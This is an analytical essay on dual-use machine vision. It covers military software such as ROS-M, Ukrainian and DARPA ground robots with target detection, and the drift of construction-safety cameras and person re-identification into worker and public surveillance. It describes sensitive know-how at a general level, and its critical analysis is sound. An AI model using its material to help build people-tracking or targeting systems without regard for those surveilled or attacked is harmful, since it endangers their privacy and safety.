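The framework is the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software that lets a robot's programs, such as a camera driver, a mapper and a route planner, exchange data. According to MilitarySpot, Brian Gerkey, head of the foundation behind ROS, told a panel including an Army official that sharing code means "you're not constantly reinventing the wheel". ROS had about a million users by then.

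The US government spent nearly a decade developing ROS-M, a military version of the Robot Operating System. Most of the planned additions have little to do with how a robot sees. An early plan, in slides hosted by the NDIA, a defence industry association, includes stronger security, tools unique to military needs, ways to verify the software, a managed registry of components, and rules on licensing and access.

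*ROS-Military* (Towler and Bries, 2018) explains that the developers wanted a shared registry because progress towards systems ready for the field had been "disappointingly slow" despite decades of military investment in automated vehicles. Companies then began adding components. *Off-road software suite to enable autonomous Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Helfrich, 2021) reports that Neya Systems contributed an off-road route planner that works with RTK. RTK uses ROS, and Robotics 24/7's *DoD Chooses Stratom for Stage II of Modular Autonomy and Robotic Software* lists a light robotic combat vehicle among the machines that run it.

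This is clearly reuse, and it presumably saved a lot of work, but none of these accounts measures how much. It also created new work, because support for the last edition of ROS 1 was due to end in 2025 and the Pentagon had to pay to move its modules to ROS 2 (Robotics & Automation News, *US DoD selects Stratom to migrate robotic systems from ROS-1 to ROS-2*). *An Open, ROS2, AGVRA-Based Autonomy Software Architecture* (2024) presents a prototype for the next generation, a government-owned design that has to meet software safety and cybersecurity requirements.

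The sensor module that Lichtenfeld and colleagues left behind at the chemical plant also ran on ROS 2. A German rescue robot and American combat vehicles share a software foundation. This makes it easier to move a component from one to the other, but it isn't evidence that anyone has moved the rescue software.

Some software also passes from the military to civilians. The U.S. Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) announces that any ROS user can download a tool the Army uses to record data in tests of its robotic combat vehicles. The Army's *Annually released, government-owned autonomous software plays key role in student competition* reports that student teams have built vehicles with RTK for a competition the Army hosts.

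### Humanitarian and military mine clearance

*The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) uses demining as an example of dual use. It cites 6,279 landmine casualties in 2024, 90 per cent of them civilians, and describes two attempts to find mines with computer vision. Filipi and colleagues used drones to film trained honeybees, which gather near traces of explosive. Vivoli and colleagues created synthetic microwave images of buried mines because real training images are scarce. NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme sponsored both efforts. Garcia and Katirai warn that an army could use the same systems to clear its way into enemy territory.

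They document military funding but not military reuse, and humanitarian demining and military breaching have different requirements. Humanitarian deminers have to find nearly every mine, because families will farm the land afterwards, and they can take their time. An attacking army wants a single lane through the minefield as fast as possible and may accept some risk of missing a mine. Watching bees would be impractical for soldiers under fire. Transfer is more plausible for the microwave images, since better training data could help any system that uses a similar sensor.

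Armies can also clear a lane without finding each mine. In October 2025, a US Army brigade paired DARPA's heavy off-road vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that blasts a path through a minefield. The demonstration relied on research into driving over rough ground, not on mine detection, which the Army is developing separately. Soldier Systems Daily's *Army Researchers Modernize Breaching for Ground Platforms Through AI-Enabled Explosive Hazard Detection* (2026) describes a project to find explosive hazards from ground vehicles, with the stated aim of increasing soldiers' "lethality and survivability". The humanitarian projects might contribute to that project, but the Army doesn't depend on them.

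### Bulldozers for an air base

Construction offers firmer evidence. In February 2024, the US Army awarded AIM a contract for a "fully autonomous kit" for a D7R bulldozer of its 20th Engineer Brigade, including installation and training (notice reproduced in SAM Daily's *Fully Autonomous kit, D7R Dozer Install and Training*, 2024). The Air Force later awarded AIM contracts worth nearly $5 million for building remote air bases and repairing runways. AIM had already developed its system for mining and construction, and it had worked with the Army on clearing landmines.

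The machines map a site, clear it and move earth for the Air Force, much as they do for a mining company. For runway repair, they must also tell unexploded ordnance from rocks, which a machine in a quarry would rarely need to do. Near the front, the Army would also want the armour that it plans for its other commercial bulldozers.

None of this helps a robot find or attack people, but it still has military value. Sadilek points out that the best fighter jets are of little use without a place to take off.

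### Firms that grew out of DARPA-funded research

Technology also moves from military to civilian work. Armed forces developed thermal imaging largely to see at night, and firefighters now use it to see through smoke. DARPA wants its off-road software to find civilian uses too. It tells investors that the software is "readily transferable" to farming, construction, mining and transport, and names Overland AI and FieldAI among the companies that grew out of the programme. DARPA is advertising to investors, so this claim alone isn't strong evidence, but both companies work for civilian and military customers.

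Overland AI grew out of Boots's laboratory at the University of Washington, and *Overland AI*, a page from the university's commercialisation office, UW CoMotion, describes the company as having "a focus on defense". In January 2026, Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *CAL FIRE and Overland AI test ground vehicles for wildfire response* reported that California's fire agency had tested two of the company's ULTRA vehicles for carrying supplies and supporting firefighting. The vehicles also moved to high ground, where they might later relay communications, according to International Fire & Safety Journal's *Autonomous ground vehicles trialled for wildfire response supplies and PTZ overwatch*.

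About ten weeks later, Overland AI (2026) announced that four ULTRA vehicles had spent a month in an Army exercise, where they carried supplies, scouted and took part in missions against drones. The wildfire trial and the Army exercise used the same type of vehicle for some of the same tasks. Much of the difference was in the equipment the vehicles carried and the goals of the people around them.

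FieldAI's history is harder to classify as military or civilian. According to FieldAI's *Our Journey*, the team began in 2016 with a NASA project to explore lava tubes as practice for caves on Mars. It won the urban round of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge in 2020, joined the off-road programme, and founded the company in 2023 to automate industrial work. FieldAI's *Field-Deployed General Robot Intelligence* now lists construction, mining and "Federal" among the company's industries, and the company's recent announcements include a deployment on building sites with the Japanese contractor Kajima in November 2026.

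FieldAI's *Field Foundation Models (FFMs)* offers government customers models for gathering data in unmapped places without GPS, under the same name as the models the company sells to builders. The robots can also be the same. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* describes running FieldAI's software on Spot, its four-legged robot, which the team had already used in the DARPA challenge. A company in this position has a commercial reason to keep its civilian and military versions similar, because each improvement can then serve both groups.

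Some projects develop technology for both civilian and military use from the start, so nothing has to be transferred. The drone-swarm project that Longo studied, partly financed by the Dutch Research Council, is developing one technology for soldiers and first responders.

### Whether perception is the hard part

Engineers who have put robots into service might object that poor vision was never the obstacle for armies. A robot also needs a protected radio, sealed housings, spare parts, trained operators and months of testing. If perception were a tenth of the total work, a free and perfect vision system would save only that tenth. The chemical plant supports this view, since the team had modern sensors and software but couldn't use them. Lichtenfeld and colleagues add that research software is often less reliable than commercial software, which matters when a failure could damage the site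 or hurt someone.

Military contracts also suggest that a working driving model still has to be integrated into vehicles. Scout AI (2025) already had a model for driving military vehicles with cameras alone when it won an Army contract to install it on infantry vehicles. The contract still allows 16 months for integration and demonstrations, after which the Army may buy up to $150 million worth. Detroit Defense and FieldAI Federal, FieldAI's defence subsidiary, say in a joint announcement that FieldAI supplies the autonomy software, while Detroit Defense fits it to vehicles and supports them for the rest of their service lives.

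But this other work has arguably shrunk as well. In IEEE Spectrum, Righetti and Boulanin argue that cheap drones, spare parts, 3D printers and open software let people with little money or technical background repurpose robots for military use. Pretrained models also reduce the number of training examples they have to collect. Not every army needs its robots to be durable, either. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, notes that Ukraine is buying expendable ground robots that are simpler than many American ones.

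The value of extra reliability depends on the consequences of a failure. A robot that survives each mission with probability p completes an average of p/(1 − p) missions before one destroys it, which is 4 missions if p is 0.8 and 49 if p is 0.98. If the only consequence of failure is losing the robot, the more reliable version is worth buying only if it costs less than about 12 times as much. An army that can accept losing robots can therefore skip much of the testing and hardening. The civilian team at the chemical plant couldn't, because dropping a tool near the reactor might have caused an explosion.

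The objection therefore holds for a scout that must travel 15 kilometres, stay hidden and return, but it is much weaker for a cheap robot on a short one-way trip. Cheap parts account for more of that difference than pretrained models do, because the models mainly reduce the work on perception, which the objectors themselves describe as the smaller share. Neither cheap parts nor pretrained models provide a radio that resists jamming.

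Lichtenfeld and colleagues, who work on rescue robots, suggest avoiding the cost of hardening by building cheaper, "disposable" sensor modules, with a lidar and cameras, that a team could accept losing to contamination. Such a module could have recorded the inside of the plant even without a radio link. It would work equally well on a robot that an army expects to lose, provided someone could recover the recording.

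## What military ground robots now do with machine vision

Ukraine already uses ground robots that it expects to lose. They carried out 25,143 missions in August 2026, about 800 a day, compared with 7,511 in all of January, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. News reports often call military robots "autonomous" or "AI-controlled", terms that can describe a robot that only stops for obstacles or one that finds its own way across a hillside.

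### From remote control to target recognition

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot by watching its video. With driving assistance, the person stays in charge while software does part of the work, such as spotting obstacles or keeping the robot moving for a while after the radio link fails. In autonomous driving on a mapped route, software steers the robot along a surveyed path. On unknown ground, the software must also find the path.

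Automated target recognition, in which software picks out people or vehicles as possible targets, is separate from self-driving. A teleoperated robot may have it, and a supply robot that drives itself may not. A person may still decide whether to attack a target that the software recognises.

| Level | What the person does | What machine vision does | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers throughout | Little or nothing | Most of Ukraine's supply robots |
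| Driving assistance | Supervises and takes over when necessary | Finds obstacles and passable ground | TENCORE's AI KIT, a module for Ukrainian robots |
| Autonomous driving on a mapped route | Sets the route and speeds, takes over in hard places | Recognises the road, its edges and obstacles | The Lava Regiment's 20-kilometre supply run |
| Autonomous driving on unknown ground | Sets the task | Judges the terrain and finds a path | DARPA's RACER vehicles |
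| Automated target recognition | Reviews detections and decides whether to attack | Marks possible targets | DARPA's four-vehicle test in Kentucky |

### What Ukraine's robots carry

Most of Ukraine's ground-robot missions deliver supplies or bring back wounded soldiers. UNITED24 Media also lists clearing mines, laying mines and assaults. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. A 2 per cent combat share looks too high for the whole country, since it would mean about 500 combat missions in August, and UNITED24 Media puts the number of robot assaults so far only in the dozens. The brigade has its own ground-robot battalion and may use robots in combat more than most units do, or it may count mine-laying as combat.

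Robots took over supply work because drones had made it dangerous for people. Bidochko describes loads moving from trucks to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tons a month a year later.

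The ministry's totals include every method of control, but people must have steered nearly all of these robots. TENCORE, a Ukrainian manufacturer, had delivered more than 20 of its AI driving modules by November, according to Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026). If 25 robots with the module had gone out every day in August, they would have carried out 775 missions, or 3 per cent of the total. Other companies are developing similar software, but it would have to be far more common than TENCORE's to raise that share much.

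Larger machines can be teleoperated too. Engineers in the National Guard's Khartiia corps converted an American M113 armoured personnel carrier for mine clearance and supply, with cameras that send live video to an operator. The operator has to concentrate for hours, and a mistake can end the mission. Khartiia's best-known experiment with autonomous driving was partly meant to relieve the operator.

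### Twenty kilometres along a scanned route

In October 2026, Khartiia's Lava Regiment sent a robot on a 20-kilometre supply run in the Kharkiv sector. Software drove 93 per cent of the way and an operator drove the remaining 1.4 kilometres, according to the regiment's account in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026).

The method needs two robots, according to *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. The first travels the route and scans it with lidar, and software turns the scan into a 3D model. The supply robot then follows the model while using its cameras to look for the road, the verges and obstacles. The operator can alter the route and set a speed for each stretch.

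The scan removes much of the difficulty of off-road driving. The robot can find its position by comparing its surroundings with the model, and it can avoid dead ends that the scan has already revealed. The cameras mainly have to deal with changes since the scan, such as a new wreck on the road. But another robot has to cross the ground first to make the scan, and its lidar may reveal its position. A unit would also have to repeat the scan if shelling changed the ground too much.

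InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), citing an interview with Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, reports that the operator took over when the robot reached dense vegetation. Such vegetation also confuses lidar-based systems in university trials. The article adds that software can so far handle only 20 to 30 per cent of typical routes on its own, because of difficult terrain and barriers.

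If that figure is a share of each route's length, an operator would still drive 14 to 16 kilometres of a typical 20-kilometre run. If it is a share of the number of routes, most routes remain unsuitable. Either way, the October route was much easier than usual, which is sensible for a first trial but makes 93 per cent a poor guide to everyday performance.

Kopach wants operators to become dispatchers who each supervise several vehicles. An operator who drives 7 per cent of each route could in theory look after 14 robots, assuming that distance is a fair measure of time and no two robots need help at once. An operator who drives 70 to 80 per cent couldn't manage even two. A more immediate benefit is that the crew can watch for mines and Russian drones while the software steers (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*).

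### Seventeen hours with an AI module

In late August 2026, soldiers of the 429th Achilles Brigade used TENCORE's AI KIT on a 17-hour combat mission. The module was fitted to TerMIT robots, which TENCORE also makes. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported these details in December, all of them from TENCORE.

Off the road, the module looks for a route or for tracks left by other vehicles. Following old tracks is a simple way to avoid bad ground, but it makes the robot's path easier for an enemy to predict. The module estimates whether the robot can cross the ground ahead, and fixed rules determine whether the robot continues and what it does if it can't. The module needs an obstacle's size and nature but not its name, so it treats a fallen tree and a wrecked car alike. At night and in bad weather, it uses a thermal camera.

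A seventeen-hour mission is long, but its duration doesn't show how far the robots travelled or how often a person took over. The module also works while a robot is standing still, so the robots may have spent some of that time waiting.

TENCORE's statements leave some doubt about how independent the robots are. In November its chief executive, Maksym Vasylichenko, told Militarnyi that the module's main use was to continue a mission after jamming had cut off communications and positioning. In December the company said it was still working on robots that keep moving without an operator, communications or GPS, and that most of the missions customers ask for require this. The statements could both be true if the robot can follow a preset response when the link fails, such as continuing for a stretch, but can't complete a whole route alone. The AI KIT would then be advanced driving assistance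 rather than autonomous driving on unknown ground.

TENCORE calls the August mission the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground platforms. Katola (2026) notes in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that in November TENCORE said only that its first combat mission, presumably the same one, was "maybe" the world's first, and did not name the unit. 24 Канал had meanwhile described the Lava Regiment's October drive as the first of its kind in combat.

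Such claims are hard to check, partly because armies keep successful missions secret as well as failed ones. Vasylichenko said TENCORE had stayed quiet about its first mission so that the enemy would not learn what the company was developing. The company now has 210 more modules scheduled for delivery, which gives it a reason to publicise successes but not failures.

### Bringing back the wounded

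Some of the strongest evidence that ground robots are useful comes from evacuations. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, Ukrainian commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a Bizon robot to fetch a wounded soldier. It travelled about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived.

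In another case that Bidochko describes, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots on the way to him, but no rescuers died in those attempts. The seventh robot brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. The route must have been unusually dangerous, because if each robot had faced a one-in-four chance of destruction, six losses in a row would happen only about once in 4,000 attempts (0.25⁶).

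The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers. Newer robots can carry more people at once. *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a car-sized robot for the National Guard that carries 1.5 tons of cargo or three wounded soldiers. The Lava Regiment plans to try its autonomous driving system on evacuations next.

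Evacuating wounded soldiers requires better driving than delivering supplies. A jolt that may do little harm to a crate of water could seriously hurt a person with a broken leg, and a crew can't abandon a passenger as it might abandon a load. Research on predicting how bumpy the ground will be, such as TRAIL, could therefore help wounded soldiers directly.

Better machine vision would also help armed robots, because they can be built on the same vehicles. According to Janes, the TerMIT can carry a 40-millimetre grenade launcher or a machine gun, and Ukrainian troops sometimes fit a different remote weapon station from the one the manufacturer supplied. Software that steers a TerMIT around a rock works much the same when the robot is armed as when it carries a stretcher.

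### Assaults by armed robots

UNITED24 Media describes a robot with a gun turret as a remotely operated assault unit, so a person normally aims and fires. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat carried one such robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot drove ashore and fired on targets. Its machine gun had an "AI-assisted targeting system", according to Bidochko. This might be software that suggests targets, or that only keeps the gun pointed at a target a soldier has chosen. The gun was remotely operated, which suggests that a soldier still decided when to fire.

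Russian drones defeated a much larger attack, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Better terrain vision could have helped the robots reach their targets sooner, but it wouldn't have hidden them from aircraft or shot the drones down. Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, and his argument depends more on cheap production than on clever software. He says Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack may succeed.

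Robots have apparently done better when infantry followed them. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes Operation Vivaldi in the Donbas, in which ground robots got through Russian lines, disrupted the defences and cleared a way for soldiers. It credits the operation and its use of drones with retaking dozens of square miles. One of its two writers is an anonymous American veteran who has fought alongside Ukrainian forces, so he knows the fighting well but is not neutral. The comparison with the failed assault is also loose, since the ground and the defenders were different.

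### A detection in Kentucky and scouts in Kenya

DARPA's RACER vehicles are more advanced than Ukraine's robots at driving on unknown ground. They need neither GPS nor a pre-mapped route, according to Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* reports that DARPA ran eight major experiments with the vehicles' software. On 15 October 2026, DARPA used four of the vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, to look for enemy targets as well as to drive.

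US European Command had asked whether such vehicles could go ahead of American troops and find enemy forces. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes the test, in which an operator received satellite images of a simulated threat and sent the robots to investigate. One vehicle climbed a hill while three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away.

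The robots drove and detected targets, and a person decided what to do about them. The lead vehicle had a drone that could inspect a target more closely or carry an explosive. The operator could review the findings and choose whether to launch the drone. Jason Gregory of DARPA says the vehicles do not fire until a human gives the order, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also reports that an operator must approve any engagement.

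The satellite images made the task easier by narrowing the area the robots had to search. The difficulty also depends on the target's size. With the 3,840-pixel, 60-degree camera in the earlier example, a vehicle 3 metres wide would cover about 40 pixels at 300 yards, while a person half a metre wide would cover about 7. Detecting a vehicle would therefore be weak evidence that the system could find a person at the same distance. One demonstration also can't establish how often the software misses targets or raises false alarms.

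Human approval protects against some false alarms, because the operator can look at the picture and reject a mistaken target. It protects much less against misses. If the software fails to detect a hidden soldier, the operator may never look at that part of the hillside. The quality of the picture also limits how well the operator can judge a target. DARPA planned further tests in December to collect soldiers' opinions of the system.

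The British Army has also tried ground robots as scouts. During Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya, two tracked Gereon vehicles from ARX Robotics spotted targets ahead of the troops. Szondy (2026) reports in *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* that the vehicles were linked directly to the Army's digital targeting network for the first time. They worked with the ASGARD command-and-control network and with HX-2 drones, which carry explosives and crash into their targets.

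The tenfold gain in the title refers to the whole cycle from finding a target to attacking it, so it doesn't measure how well the robots see or whether the attacks were better chosen. A direct digital link could save a lot of time even if a soldier watching the video identified every target. If a process that used to take ten minutes now takes one, anyone who has to approve the attack has less than a minute to check the target, unless the Army deliberately allows more time for that step.

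### Drones, radio links, mud and money

Ukraine often loses ground robots to mines, small drones, gunfire, broken communications and difficult terrain, according to Bidochko. InternetUA reports that a robot usually lasts only three or four missions on active parts of the front. By the earlier formula for expendable robots, this means a robot is lost on 20 to 25 per cent of missions.

A figure from TENCORE gives a rough idea of the losses that better driving software could prevent. Vasylichenko says that, by one commander's statistics, the AI KIT has helped save more than 30 per cent of his unit's robots. If the module prevented 30 per cent of losses, a loss rate of 20 per cent would fall to 14 per cent and a robot would last about six missions instead of four, but most losses would still occur. The figure was made public by the company that sells the module, and it may be based on only a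 handful of robots, since only a couple of dozen modules were in use.

By the same numbers, going from four missions to six makes each robot about one and a half times as useful, so a vision module would pay for itself only if it cost less than about half as much as the robot. An army might pay more to protect a wounded passenger, but for ordinary supply runs, a second cheap robot could be a better purchase than an excellent but expensive vision system.

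Better vision would probably help most where the radio link fails. A robot that can find its own way may still deliver its load after its operator loses the video, when a teleoperated robot would no longer be useful. One of the Lava Regiment's aims was also to depend less on a continuous link, including the Starlink satellite service. A scout or an armed robot would gain less if it still had to send pictures to someone who decides whether to attack.

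Vision helps less with mud. A robot may recognise mud on camera and go around it, but a narrow route between minefields may leave no room to do so, and vision can't free a robot that is already stuck. Some of the routes that Ukraine's software can't handle may be too rough for its vehicles even with better software. A bigger robot could cross more of them and carry more, but drones would spot it more easily.

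Drones overhead are probably the hardest problem for ground vision to solve, but it can help indirectly by making robots faster. The Bizon near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to travel 24 kilometres, an average of about 2 kilometres an hour including stops. At the 20 miles per hour that RACER vehicles have reached on rough ground, the same trip would take about 45 minutes, and drones would have much less time to find the robot. But the wounded soldier might not survive the ride at that speed, and a small, cheap robot may be unable to go that fast whatever software it has.

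## From worksite safety cameras to surveillance of people

A fixed camera can run much of the same vision software as a robot. *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* (Do and Pham, 2026) describes a camera system that looks for people without helmets on building sites. The camera streams video to a detector, which labels each head as helmeted or bare. An alert module then assesses whether a bare head needs attention and, if so, notifies a supervisor.

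Do and Pham call one step "face recognition", but it only locates faces. The software draws boxes around faces and helmets, pairs them, and counts a face without a helmet as a violation. Face recognition usually means comparing a face with a database to identify the person, which a helmet check doesn't require. The detector's mean average precision was above 97 out of 100. However, the images included more than 1,200 selfies, and the training pictures were neither very blurry nor very distant, so the score is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on someone at the far end of a site.

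To warn a person near a machine, the software also estimates where both are on the ground and raises an alarm when they get too close. *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (2026) mentions a system of this kind, which combines a detector with location tracking to alert workers to hazards. If someone draws the danger zone along a fence instead of around an excavator, much the same calculation detects trespassers, and neither use requires identifying the person. *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces*, a survey of British professionals, lists both proximity warnings and intrusion detection as examples of "smart surveillance".

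### Following a person and recognising them again

A detector processes each frame separately. A tracker follows people across frames by predicting where each person's bounding box will be in the next frame and matching the predictions to the new detections by position and appearance. This works if a worker passes briefly behind a truck, but not if they leave for an hour.

Longer gaps require person re-identification. A network is trained to reduce each picture of a person to a list of features, called an embedding, that is similar for pictures of the same person. The software then compares each new embedding with stored ones. The method doesn't need a visible face. *ENTIRe-ID* (2024), which introduces a dataset of 13,540 people, presents re-identification as a complement to face recognition where faces are hard to use.

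Re-identification gets harder as the number of people grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two people in 1 per cent of comparisons. On a site with 50 workers, a returning worker has a 39 per cent chance of being wrongly matched to at least one of the other 49 (1 − 0.99⁴⁹). In a station with 10,000 people, one person would get about 100 false matches. A system that works on a building site may therefore be useless in a city, although workers in identical vests and helmets are harder to tell apart than pedestrians.

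The research nevertheless moves easily between the two settings. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI Smart Spaces*, present a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA with 282 hours of video from 1,799 cameras, mostly in simulated warehouses, hospitals and shops. Competing teams track people, forklifts and robots from camera to camera, and their score at a given matching threshold is

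HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

where DetA measures how well a system finds things and AssA how well it keeps their identities straight. A system with 0.9 for detection and 0.4 for association scores 0.6. To warn a forklift driver, a system needs good detection and perhaps a few seconds of tracking to estimate speed. To follow one person around a building for an hour, it needs good association. A team that wants a high score has to improve both, even if it only cares about forklifts.

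Warehouse tracking also shares datasets with surveillance research. *Multi-Camera Worker Tracking in Logistics Warehouse Considering Wide-Angle Distortion* (2025) cites the paper that introduced DukeMTMC, a set of recordings from eight surveillance cameras on the Duke University campus. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that the people recorded had not consented. Duke withdrew the dataset in June 2019 after press coverage, but copies kept circulating. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) still uses it as one of two main benchmarks.

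*Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) moves from tracking in warehouses to tracking on the street. It fine-tunes a tracker on 360 frames of real outdoor pedestrians, only three minutes of video at two frames per second. The test used the remaining 20 seconds from the same place, so it doesn't show how well the tracker would work on another street.

Wang and colleagues treat the people in their data much better than Duke did. The public videos show only simulated people, and everyone filmed in the two real warehouses signed a consent form. The team says it does not authorise using the dataset for surveillance of real individuals. *ENTIRe-ID* blurs faces, partly to protect the people pictured. These measures reduce the harm done by collecting the data, but they don't make the resulting software less useful for surveillance. Training on blurred faces may even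 teach a network to recognise people without seeing their faces. *Dynamic Template Initialization for Part-Aware Person Re-ID* (2022) is unusually frank in saying that techniques from its own field are driving the growth of public surveillance.

### When a safety system keeps records on people

Sriram, Mokaria and Singh (2026), in *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification*, built a system that tracks individual workers. It processes video from wall-mounted and body-worn cameras after the shift ends. One model detects workers, machines and protective gear, a second outlines each worker, and a vision-language model (VLM) checks for violations. The system stores an embedding for each worker to recognise people who leave and return. It writes a safety report on every worker, with times and pictures, and highlights workers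 with repeated violations.

Besides missing helmets, the system flags bad posture, such as bending the trunk by more than 48 degrees, which it detects by estimating the angles of people's joints. It also looks for unsafe behaviour, including running and using a phone. A foreman could use the records of phone use to prevent accidents or to find out who was slacking.

A live alarm can save someone from a reversing truck without identifying them, but a report written after the shift can only help by changing what people do later. There is a reasonable case for trying, since 1,055 construction workers died of injuries in the United States in 2023, and strain from bad posture builds up over many shifts. For some purposes, though, a count without names would be enough. If twelve people worked without gloves at the same wall, the site manager can send gloves there without knowing who they were.

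Errors also become more serious once they go on a person's record. Sriram and colleagues' system could assign one worker's violations to another through a false match, and the team has not measured how often that happens. The team reports that checking each violation in three passes raised precision by about 12 per cent. But the three developers judged the violations themselves, using the same 12 videos they had used to develop the system.

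Safety monitoring becomes monitoring of people when a system links what it detects to individuals and keeps the result. Employers can then use the record for other purposes, and *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) reviews cases in which their monitoring exceeded its stated purpose. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), based on interviews and Reddit posts, workers often didn't know what monitoring systems collected or how employers used the data. Much of that study concerns software that tracks computer use, but workers can't easily tell what a camera records either.

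Models that take typed instructions, such as Grounding DINO, are easier to repurpose. An employer could type a new instruction to make the system detect people talking in groups instead of people without gloves, though it might do the new task badly.

Automation can also protect privacy. *Untapped Potential of Unobtrusive Observation for Studying Health Behaviors* suggests that nobody needs to watch the recordings once researchers have validated a vision model. A system that checks for helmets and deletes its video after each alert could intrude less than a supervisor who watches the screen all day. This benefit depends on the system actually deleting the video, which the people on camera usually can't verify.

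Whether a helmet checker counts as surveillance depends on the definition. Garcia and Katirai compare a neutral definition with a critical one, and adopt the critical one. Ball and colleagues' neutral definition is attention to a person or to factors associated with a person, which covers both the helmet checker and a robot searching rubble for survivors. Fuchs's critical definition requires potential or actual harm, coercion, control, unequal power or something similar. It would normally exclude the rescue robot, but it might still include the helmet checker, since an employer has power over workers and any record could harm them. The choice of definition greatly affects estimates of how much of computer vision is surveillance.

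### Counting papers and patents

The best-known count began as a preprint by Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, and *Nature* published the study in 2025. The team collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from the leading computer vision conference, CVPR, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. According to *Nature*'s press release, 90 per cent of papers and 86 per cent of patents in a random sample extracted data relating to humans, and the number of papers contributing to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

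These results come from different methods. Six people produced the 90 and 86 per cent figures by closely reading 100 papers and 100 patents. They found that 71 per cent of the papers dealt with human bodies or body parts, 18 per cent with places such as homes, offices and roads, and 1 per cent with other personal information. Only 1 per cent dealt exclusively with non-human data, and the rest did not specify. This classification follows the neutral definition, so it would include a detector for earthquake survivors and might include software that judges whether a street is passable.

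Co-author Luca Soldaini defends such a broad count in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. He argues that even a self-driving car built to avoid pedestrians collects images of them without their consent, and that police have requested such footage. Kalluri and colleagues also found papers that use the word "object" for people, which a search for only "person" would miss. Both points support treating object detection as potentially relevant to surveillance, though they don't show that most of it serves that purpose.

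The fivefold rise is based on a software search that labelled a patent "surveillance" if it contained at least one term from a list. The list includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "man", "office", "street", "purchase" and "recommend", so even the phrase "on the other hand" would seem to be enough. The team checked each term by reading ten patents that contained it and dropped terms that proved unreliable. Ten patents is a small sample, since a term that gave the wrong label a quarter of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of being right in all ten.

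Small errors also add up, because a paper counts as linked to surveillance if any patent citing it contains a listed word. If 30 per cent of patents contained one for an unrelated reason, a paper cited by five patents would have an 83 per cent chance of being counted (1 − 0.7⁵). The share of patented papers linked to surveillance rose from 50 to 79 per cent between the 1990s and the 2010s, and part of that rise could come from papers being cited by more patents or from patents getting longer.

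Most of the fivefold rise reflects the field's growth. The number of papers cited by any patent grew by a factor of 3.5, from 664 to 2,327, while the surveillance share grew by a factor of about 1.6. Together, these give a rise of roughly 5.5 times. The shift in the papers' titles from words like "edge" and "surfaces" to words like "person" and "action" is better evidence that research interests changed.

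In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) arrived at a far lower figure by counting papers that mentioned any of six research tasks, including face recognition, person re-identification and crowd counting. These made up about 5.5 per cent of some 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019. Even this count is not especially strict, since it classes "person detection" as re-identification.

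| Source | What it counts | What qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalluri and colleagues, by hand | 100 papers and 100 patents | Any data relating to humans | 90% and 86% |
| Kalluri and colleagues, by software | Papers from the 2010s that patents cite | A citing patent contains a listed word | 79% |
| Acharya and colleagues | About 260,000 papers | One of six surveillance tasks | 5.5% |
| Garcia and Katirai | 469 conference sponsors | Documented military or surveillance ties | 44% |

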